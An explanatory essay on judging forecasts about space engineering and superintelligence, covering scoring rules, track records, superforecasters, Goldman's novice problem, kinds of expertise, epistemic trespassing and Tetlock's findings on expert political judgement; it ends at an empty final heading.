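# Whose judgement to trust on claims about building in space and superintelligence: domain expertise, track records and hype

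## What is being claimed, and how is a forecast judged?

Technology forecasting means estimating what people will be able to build, by when and at what price. Most forecasts deal with ordinary matters such as next year's battery prices, but a few deal with changes far larger than any seen before. Two kinds of these claims now get a great deal of attention. Space-scale claims concern engineering in orbit, on other planets or across the solar system, far beyond anything yet built. Superintelligence claims concern AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most investors, officials and voters lack the training to check either kind, so in practice they have to decide whom to believe.

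In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that his rocket company, SpaceX, had bought his AI company, xAI. He estimated that within two to three years space would be the "lowest cost way to generate AI compute", meaning the cheapest place to run the computers behind AI (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). On superintelligence, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in a September 2024 essay that it might arrive in "a few thousand days".

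Both men lead companies that gain if the public believes them, which makes them interested sources. An interested source can still be right, and sceptics can have interests too. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which builds data centres on land, told the Associated Press that he would be surprised to see data centres move to orbit. Domain experts have trained, working knowledge of the field a question belongs to, as a thermal engineer does on cooling a satellite. Many work for interested sources. Enthusiasts follow a subject closely and argue for it in public, with or without training, and committed sceptics do the same but argue against it. Any of these people, whatever their job title, can become a hype source, someone whose claims owe more to the wish for attention, money or influence than to evidence.

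Superforecasters are a different sort of authority, generalists whom researchers selected for high measured accuracy. The name comes from a public tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched in 2011. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions over four years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021); one was whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, and each year they put the top 2% of forecasters into elite groups to work together. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists law, pharmacy, photography and mathematics among their backgrounds. The questions ranged too widely for anyone to be an expert on all of them.

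### One bold sentence, five questions

Here is an invented claim: "By 2045 a factory on the Moon will supply satellites with solar panels more cheaply than any factory on Earth, and heavy industry will begin to leave the planet." This one prediction contains at least five questions, and different people know the answers.

| Part of the claim | What it asks about the lunar factory | Whose knowledge bears on it |
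|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | Does the Moon have the materials and energy, with no law of nature in the way? | Physicists, planetary scientists |
| Engineering | Can machines refine silicon and assemble panels there, through abrasive dust and two-week nights, with hardly anyone to repair them? | Process, robotics and spacecraft engineers |
| Cost | Would a delivered panel be cheaper than one launched from Earth, counting the price of the factory? | Cost estimators, manufacturing and launch economists |
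| Date | Would it happen by 2045, and not by 2095? | Students of how long large projects take, forecasters with good track records |
| Consequences | Would heavy industry follow, and what would happen to crowded orbits and to jobs on Earth? | Economists, lawyers, specialists in orbital debris |

Some made-up numbers show why the split matters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that physics allows the factory, a 70% chance that engineers ever make it work if physics allows it, a 40% chance that it ever beats Earth on price if it works, and a 10% chance that this happens by 2045 if it ever happens. Multiplying these gives just under 3%, and the clause about heavy industry lowers the figure again. So a planetary scientist can call the factory entirely possible while a forecaster gives it less than a 3% chance of beating Earth on price by 2045. The two don't disagree, because they are answering different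 questions.

Many bad arguments about the future use a conclusion about one row of that table to support a conclusion about another. Enthusiasts go from "no law of physics forbids it" to "it is coming soon". Sceptics see an absurd date or price and conclude that the thing cannot be done at all.

Real claims can be divided into parts in the same way. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) covers launch, cooling, radiation, chip failure and permits under separate headings. The most recent change was in permits. In November 2026 the US communications regulator approved up to a million SpaceX data-centre satellites, with the first due in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. That approval is not evidence about cost. For superintelligence, the separate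 questions are whether machines can in principle outthink the best humans, whether any known method leads there, what the chips and electricity would cost, when it would arrive, and what would happen next. A researcher who trains AI models has working knowledge of the methods but may not know much about electricity grids or labour markets.

### Making a forecast checkable

Before anyone can score a forecast, its author has to say what would make it correct. Forecasters call these terms the resolution criteria. For example, IARPA's tournament asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. Readers could disagree about what "significant" meant, so the organisers defined it as at least 20 people infected and five casualties (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

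Altman's sentence fails this test. "A few thousand days" could mean 2,000, which would end in 2030, or 5,000, which would end in 2038, and "might" allows that it may never happen. Musk's is better because its window closes in early 2029, but it doesn't specify whose costs count, or whether one small satellite that beats one expensive site on the ground would be enough. Critics are generally no more careful, and "I'll be surprised" gives neither a date nor a number.

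The forecaster next looks for a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The tournament's training course taught people to look for comparison classes before turning to the details of a case. If companies had met one in five of their announced dates for new rockets (an invented figure), 20% would be a sensible starting point for the next such date, to be adjusted for the particulars. It is harder to choose the right class. The lunar factory belongs with delayed space projects, but also with factories on other worlds, of which there are no past examples. The lack of examples doesn't make the probability zero, but it leaves the forecaster without a base rate for that class, so they have to rely on looser comparisons or on knowledge of the field.

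### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters who state probabilities can be good in two separate ways. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rained on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Mellers and colleagues observe that expert predictions are better where feedback is regular and clear, and they name meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as groups that are well calibrated in their own domains. People in these groups do not have to wait twenty years to learn whether a prediction was right.

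Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose 100 bold claims about technology fall due and 30 come true. A forecaster who gave every claim 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which claims to take seriously. A second forecaster gave 10% to 60 of the claims, of which six came true, and 60% to the other 40, of which 24 came true. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, and also separated the more likely claims from the less likely ones. A sceptic who gives every grand claim 5% will be calibrated too if one in twenty succeeds, but does not help identify which claims will succeed.

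### Two ways to keep score

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, the usual mark for an uninformed forecast, as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ForecastBench*, a test of AI forecasting. Some studies, including the 2015 tournament paper, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score.

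Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the event's own unpredictability, which no forecaster can change. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so moving a forecast up or down for effect makes the expected score worse.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take an average Brier score apart. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out the result, which in plain words is:

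Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty here is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of the events that happened. For the 100 claims above, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero. The one who said 30% every time also has zero discrimination and scores 0.21. The other has a discrimination term of 0.06 and scores 0.15.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so again lower is better. (Some authors flip the sign.) A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.69. The two scores treat extreme confidence differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets an infinite penalty,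 which is harsh but makes the logarithmic score more useful for judging people who often call things impossible.

Here are two invented forecasters, Dana and Piet, on four questions.

| Question | Outcome | Dana | Piet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new heavy rocket reach orbit by June? | Yes | 95% | 70% |
| Will the space agency cancel its lunar rover this year? | No | 5% | 30% |
| Will an AI system pass a named professional exam by December? | Yes | 95% | 70% |
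| Will a test satellite run an AI chip for 90 days without failure? | No | 95% | 60% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Average logarithmic score | | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% on three of the four questions, and they missed the same one. Dana was far closer to the truth on the other three, but her overall score is worse because the miss added 0.90 to her squared error and only 0.36 to his. By the logarithmic score, she did worse than if she had answered 50% to every question.

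Such comparisons are fair only when everyone answers the same questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who has an average Brier score of 0.16 and wants to keep it low should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even when they know that probability exactly. A pundit with an excellent record may therefore have got it by predicting only near-certain events.

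### How many questions separate skill from luck?

Had the test satellite kept running, Dana would have won easily, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against Piet's 0.11. One event reversed the ranking, so a famous hit or miss is weak evidence about the person who made the call. Even when a 70% forecast is exactly right, the event fails to happen three times in ten. The public also mostly hears about the hits. If 1,000 people each guess at five coin-flip questions, about 31 of them will get all five right by chance.

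A longer record can still rank forecasters wrongly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always ten percentage points off, on questions whose true chance is about 50%. The error worsens the average score by only 0.01 per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so after 100 questions it is 0.01, the same size as the difference in skill. The worse forecaster then still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead, which falls to about 2% after 400 questions.

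Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ask how long a track record must be to reveal a real advantage over a prediction market's prices. An 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score requires about 350 resolved questions. An advantage of 0.01 requires roughly four times as many.

Tournament winners deserve some suspicion too. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions. Between two contestants whose typical errors differed by five percentage points, the better one won about 75% of the time. But with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many middling contestants happened to err in the direction that events took. The effect is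 weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, which Aldous calls unrealistic, since real forecasters read the same news.

Real tournament data give stronger evidence of skill. Mellers and colleagues followed 743 people over 199 questions and two years. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. This is consistent with MacKay's figures, because averaging over a hundred people cancels most of the luck. A short record can therefore separate large groups by skill well before it can rank individuals. The superforecasters also stayed accurate for two years running rather than slipping back toward the average, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters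 as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. The elite teams they joined may be part of the reason, since the same paper lists a richer working environment among its explanations.

It takes roughly a few hundred questions to know that one person forecasts better than another, and fewer when the gap is wide. The questions also have to be reasonably independent, because ten forecasts that all depend on whether one rocket flies provide little more evidence than one. IARPA's tournament could supply enough questions because they stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. A company leader who makes five checkable predictions a year would need seventy years to reach 350.

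## Who counts as an expert when a claim crosses several fields?

Few of the people who make bold claims about space or superintelligence will ever have 350 scored forecasts, so a listener usually has to judge them on other evidence. Socrates raises an early version of this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Much of the modern discussion starts from *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion in the field that they would trust to settle the matter. Goldman asks whether the novice, who can't draw on prior knowledge to judge the two as another expert could, can still have good reason to believe one over the other.

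Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a large stock of true beliefs about a field and has the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly, even if their own conclusions are largely wrong. In disputes about the future, people can often check only whether someone is an expert in the weaker sense. Two rocket engineers may know the same literature and disagree about whether orbital data centres will be profitable, and it may take years to find out which of them is right.

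### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can look at the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of the experts' competence (including their credentials), and the experts' interests, biases and track records.

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because it consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only people in the field can assess. A listener without training can't check a figure for how much heat a square metre of radiator sheds, or how far that figure supports the conclusion. But they can sometimes see that one speaker rebuts every point while her opponent never manages to rebut hers, which Goldman counts as some sign of greater expertise. This sign is easy to fake, because quick, smooth answers can come from practice at debating as well as from knowing the subject. Goldman also cites the legal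 scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. That warning surely applies to people raising money for a start-up.

Credentials show that other experts have vouched for someone. Institutions certify people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental, so a credential is no more reliable than the field behind it. Goldman cites the mental health profession as a doubtful case, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes found many credentials but little proven expertise.

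Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of non-profit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the company-funded studies were wrong, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. But since company-funded studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, a listener learns much more from one that does than from a favourable one. By the same reasoning, a satellite maker who doubts that data centres will move to orbit deserves more attention than one who promises that they will. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly see it. For example, researchers who depend on the same grants may all overstate their evidence when they talk to the public.

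Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, but it isn't obvious how a person who can't judge answers in a field could know that an expert's past answers were right. He replies that a statement only specialists can judge now may be easy for anyone to check later. Today only specialists can tell whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will know. Landing a spacecraft on the Moon was a similar public test, and it was hard to pass by luck because there were endless possible sequences of steps. Proven experts can then lend credibility to the people they train.

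Novices often can't find an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. A track record is also evidence of a particular skill. A team's record of landing rockets proves that it can land them, but is much weaker evidence that it can predict launch prices ten years ahead.

### Why counting heads can fail

The number of experts on each side looks like the simplest evidence to use. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, why it can mislead. Suppose expert *X* endorses a claim. The listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

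P(*X* endorses it if it is true) / P(*X* endorses it if it is false).

When a second expert, *Y*, agrees, the listener should multiply again, this time by

P(*Y* agrees with *X* if the claim is true) / P(*Y* agrees with *X* if the claim is false).

If *Y* believes whatever *X* believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so *Y*'s agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if *Y* adopts *X*'s opinion only 40% of the time, but is equally likely to do so whether *X* is right or wrong.

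Suppose, for illustration, that an expert, *X*, endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A listener who thought a claim 50% likely to be true should raise that to 80% after *X* endorses it. If an equally good expert independently agrees, the listener should go to 94%, but if ten people just copy *X*, the listener should stay at 80%. If two more experts of the same quality, independent of *X* and of each other, then disagree with *X* and the ten copiers, the listener should drop to 20%, even though the vote is eleven to two in favour. Forecasts about orbital data centres could easily have this problem, for instance if a dozen analysts took their launch price from one company's projection.

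Experts who have discussed a claim with each other can still count separately. *Y* may have heard *X*'s reasons, searched for flaws that *X* missed, and then agreed. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that it is often a bad idea to go by how many experts are on each side, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence in at least one way. If they had good grounds for choosing whom to follow, their choice is evidence that the leader is reliable. In practice, though, a novice seldom knows who copied whom.

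### Doing the work and talking about it

Goldman's novice has to choose between two people in one field, but the lunar factory needs several fields, so it helps to know what kind of expertise each speaker has. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work. Harry Collins is himself the standard example of interactional expertise. He spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and according to a review in American Scientist, he can discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

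Neither contributory nor interactional expertise depends on a degree. After radioactive fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists had to decide how farmers should manage their sheep. The farmers knew how the animals grazed and how rainwater behaved on the hills, so Collins and Evans credit them with contributory expertise, but the scientists were reluctant to listen. It would have been enough for either side to have the interactional expertise to understand the other, but neither did. AIDS activists in San Francisco fared better with medical researchers, but only after learning the language of the science. A forecast about a lunar factory also needs someone, perhaps a cost estimator, who can question the robotics engineers and understand their answers.

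Many enthusiasts and sceptics are below this level. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's later book, lists the lower levels of expertise. These are "beer-mat knowledge", which one can recite but not use, popular understanding, and what a person can learn from a field's own publications. Even someone who has read a hundred papers may not know which ones specialists take seriously.

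Working scientists lose much of their advantage once they leave their speciality. The sociologists Collins and Evans estimate that perhaps a dozen people are deeply involved in a typical scientific controversy. Other scientists hear about it from journals, colleagues and the media, which leave out many of the doubts, so they often become certain before the specialists do. Collins and Evans therefore count scientists as members of the public for technical decisions outside their specialities. They make an exception for "referred expertise": someone who has done original work in one science knows what such work involves, and can manage a project in a related one. The heads of rocket and AI companies may have this expertise, depending on their technical background. It is a reason to listen to them on how to organise difficult engineering, but a weaker reason to listen to them on what customers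 will pay.

People without the relevant expertise can also misread a demonstration they watch. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the collision worse if left in place. That December US agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel meant to reduce fires. Flames almost completely destroyed the plane, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists knew that the crash had been more severe than planned, and judged that some passengers could have escaped. The train crash left some viewers too reassured, although many apparently doubted the chairman, and the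 airliner crash left viewers too pessimistic about the fuel. Non-experts can misread videos of rocket landings and explosions in the same way.

### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a field in which they lack expertise. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence, so a trespasser lacks at least one of these.

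Pauling crossed an obvious line, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to notice because it happens on "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether a factory on the Moon will undercut factories on Earth by 2045 is also a hybridized question. A specialist who realises this has reason to be less confident, because they know there is relevant evidence they haven't seen or can't weigh.

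The trespasser might have an excuse. Perhaps the other field has nothing useful to add, as Ballantyne believes of astrology. Perhaps the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, although it would then be odd that informed people still disagree. The most common excuse is probably that good thinking carries over from one subject to another, and Ballantyne looks at experiments on whether it does. In 1941 researchers had schoolboys in Cincinnati shoot at an underwater target. The boys who had first learned how water bends light adapted faster when the researchers changed the target's depth. But the two tasks were very similar, and researchers are often pessimistic about transfer between less similar ones. Even a modest change of setting can make people fail. Children in Brazil who calculated correctly when they sold food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.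 Success with rockets is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about AI, and vice versa.

Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field or stick to the part of the question that their own field can answer. He also treats conditional statements as safe. For example, a thermal engineer who cannot predict launch prices can still say that if they fall below some figure, cooling will not make an orbital data centre too expensive.

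Ballantyne admits, though, that somebody has to answer the whole question: "I suspect we must trespass to answer most important questions." He suggests having a colleague from the other field test the answer. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that trespassers should know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the shape of the existing debate very seriously. Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, raises a different objection: somebody has to decide where the boundaries of expertise lie. That is difficult for superintelligence, since computer scientists, economists and forecasters all have some claim to the subject.

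Superforecasters are trespassers in a loose sense, because they answer questions on subjects they never trained in. Ballantyne distrusts trespassers partly because they have no record of good judgement in the new field. But superforecasters, unlike Pauling, have a measured record across many fields, though only on questions that closed within about fourteen months.

### When does experience make judgement reliable?

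Long experience in the right field doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were very good. When they compared their views, they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that a professional's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because any public information that would help them is already in the price.

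Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

In *Competence in experts*, a review of many professions, Shanteau (1992) held that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, temperament and thinking skills. He found good performance among astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Kahneman and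 Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the normal case. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that accuracy in weather forecasting differed far more between tasks than between forecasters. A listener should therefore ask what exactly someone has had practice at, rather than whether they are an expert.

A speaker's confidence is a poor guide to whether they count as an expert. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't feel the difference between an intuition that comes from skill and one that doesn't. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance. People in professions with clear feedback and real penalties for error seem to judge the limits of their expertise better. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, typically resist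 answering questions outside their competence.

All this applies to intuition, but calculation can justify trusting forecasts that nobody has yet been able to check. Astronomers' forecasts of eclipses in the 2130s, for example, deserve trust because the theory behind them has passed so many earlier tests.

### Five specialists

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions can be applied to the specialists whom journalists and investors are likely to call.

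A spacecraft thermal engineer is close to the ideal expert. Heat obeys stable laws, engineers test hardware in vacuum chambers, and the satellite's sensors show soon after launch whether the design works. Her first impression of a radiator is therefore very reliable. It is less reliable for a radiator a thousand times bigger than any she has worked on, although she can still calculate how it would perform. Her work has given her no practice in predicting the market for computing in orbit.

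Planetary scientists get much slower feedback, and may wait ten years for a probe to check a prediction. But planets change slowly and follow well-tested physics, so a calculation of whether a planet holds enough gas to thicken its atmosphere can be convincing even though nobody has practised thickening one. Planetary scientists' intuition about how long the job would take deserves less trust, because nobody has ever deliberately re-engineered a planet.

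The machine-learning researcher probably gets the most feedback of the five. When she changes how a model learns, she can see within hours or weeks whether it improved. This teaches her how today's models respond to changes of a familiar size, though some of that knowledge goes out of date with each new generation. She gets no such feedback on a prediction that superintelligence is three years away, or thirty. Kahneman worries that good feedback on short-term tasks makes professionals overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The risk is the same for researchers who think superintelligence is near and for those who think it is far off.

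AI evaluators design and run tests of what AI systems can do. They see many models and get results fast, so they should be good at spotting when a system looks more or less capable than it is. Their results are misleading if the test questions were in a model's training data, because the model may then score highly without having the ability being tested. Evaluators wait longer to learn whether a test score predicts useful work outside the laboratory.

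Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of good performers, and they can judge whether an AI's result is correct, new and important. Whether AI will prove a given theorem by next year is a hybridized question. A mathematician knows how hard the theorem is for people, but it may not be as hard, or as easy, for a machine. A machine-learning researcher understands the AI but often can't tell a deep problem from a routine one. Recent practice also matters a great deal, because a mathematician who works with current systems every week quickly learns what they can do. One who tried a chatbot two years ago and gave up, or who was impressed by a single brilliant answer and never checked another, has had no feedback since.

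### Which expertise bears on which question?

| Part of the claim | Space-scale claims | Superintelligence | Where feedback runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | Physicists, planetary scientists | Computer scientists, cognitive scientists | Tested theory covers much of the space side, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence |
| Engineering | Thermal, robotics and process engineers | Machine-learning researchers, AI evaluators, and mathematicians on mathematics | Systems far larger or more capable than any so far |
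| Cost | Launch and manufacturing economists | Specialists in chips, data centres and electricity supply | Prices at volumes that nobody has yet produced |
| Date | Students of large projects, forecasters with track records | The same people, advised by machine-learning researchers | More than a few years ahead |
| Consequences | Economists, space lawyers, specialists in orbital debris | Economists, lawyers, security specialists | Almost everywhere, for want of a close precedent |

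Domain experts can offer relevant facts and good arguments about the bottom two rows, but nobody has judgement there that comes from repeated trial and correction, because no one has seen industry leave a planet or lived alongside superintelligence. None of these professions trains people to combine the five rows into one probability either, which takes at least interactional expertise in several fields. A listener can fairly ask anyone who answers the whole question which parts they worked out themselves and whom they consulted about the rest.

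## Do people who know a field forecast it better?

Philip Tetlock began testing experts' forecasts long before the tournament that produced the superforecasters. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over almost twenty years, on subjects such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which is still the starting point for most arguments about whether experts can forecast.

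The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of twelve years. Tetlock gave them questions with three possible answers, for example whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more, and asked how likely each answer was. He also asked them about subjects outside their field. He compared their forecasts with those of Berkeley undergraduates, several statistical rules, and an imaginary chimpanzee that gave each answer a one-in-three chance.

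*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book's figures, lists the scores below. Higher is better, and the average expert stands at zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules that expect each outcome as often as in the recent past | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Chimpanzee | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Rules that expect each case's own recent trend to continue | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |

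The best human forecasters could explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average.

Tetlock rejects the popular summary of his findings, that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test made random guessing look better than it is, because the questions were hard and offered only sensible answers. A random guesser could not, for example, predict growth of a million per cent. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, repeats Caplan's point and adds that the undergraduates did far worse than the experts, which commentators rarely mention. Some knowledge of politics clearly helped. But years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and on average, experts forecasting on their own subject had trouble beating people from other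 fields.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and famous experts

How the experts thought mattered more than what they had studied. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two kinds of thinker. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and distrust grand theories. On the scale above, the foxes scored 0.015 and the hedgehogs −0.025, which is worse than the chimpanzee. Foxes also forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. The average for all experts hides this difference, so it does not show that specialist knowledge is useless to everyone.

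One reason may be that foxes learned more from surprises. When events went against them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Hedgehogs often excused their misses by saying that the event they predicted had nearly happened, but almost none of them made the same allowance for rivals whose wrong predictions had nearly come true.

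Foxes are especially prone to overestimating the likelihood of detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the future into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, and asked for the probability of each. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. An open-minded listener could make the same mistake with a detailed plan for a lunar factory, because each stage sounds plausible when someone describes it.

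Tetlock found that better-known experts tended to make worse forecasts, though the correlation was mild. He also found that people who habitually weighed one consideration against another were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less well known (0.28). He thinks the influence runs in both directions, since journalists like to quote confident people, who like to be quoted.

In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, even though they are less accurate on average. An expert famous for foreseeing one great change is therefore quite likely to be a hedgehog. These relationships suggest that fame shouldn't count in anyone's favour, but they are weak and were found among people who study politics, so they don't justify ignoring a rocket engineer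 or an AI researcher just because they are famous.

### What selection, training and teamwork added

Tetlock's experts filled in a survey, mostly off the top of their heads, with nothing at stake. IARPA's tournament tested what people could do if they tried harder and had some help. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament attracted more than 25,000 forecasters. Five university groups competed to get the most accurate probabilities from them. Tetlock and Mellers called their group the Good Judgment Project.

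In experiments on the project's own volunteers, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested three ways to improve accuracy and found support for all of them, as reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The first was a short training course in probability, which warned people about common biases and taught them to average their estimates when they had several. The second was teamwork, which let members share information and question each other's reasons. The third was the use of elite teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams did significantly better than every other group, and their members were more likely to pass on news and ask teammates questions. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues also credit the project's win partly to new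 algorithms that combined everyone's forecasts.

Knowledge still mattered among these generalists. In a study of 743 forecasters, Mellers and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics. But this was general knowledge, of the kind a keen newspaper reader might have. Superforecasters seem to owe more of their advantage to having less noise, or random scatter, in their judgements than to extracting more information from the news.

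### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

People often repeat that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb, traced the figure to a study by Goldstein and colleagues that had made a different comparison. The study compared a prediction market, where intelligence analysts traded on the answers to forecasting questions, with the most accurate of about twenty methods for producing a single forecast from the Good Judgment Project's data. This method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

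When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups did about equally well. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. At least part of the 30% therefore came from how the project combined its forecasts, and the figure is weak evidence of how good the individual forecasters were. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

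Even a clear win over the intelligence analysts would not have shown whether generalists beat domain experts, because analysts specialise and outsiders don't know which of them traded on which question. As a reader of the review pointed out, a forecast of the rouble's price could have come from someone who studies the Horn of Africa.

Arb found few studies that compared good generalist forecasters with real specialists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% ahead. That is too little evidence to say either group is better in general.

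### Scientists predicting results in their own fields

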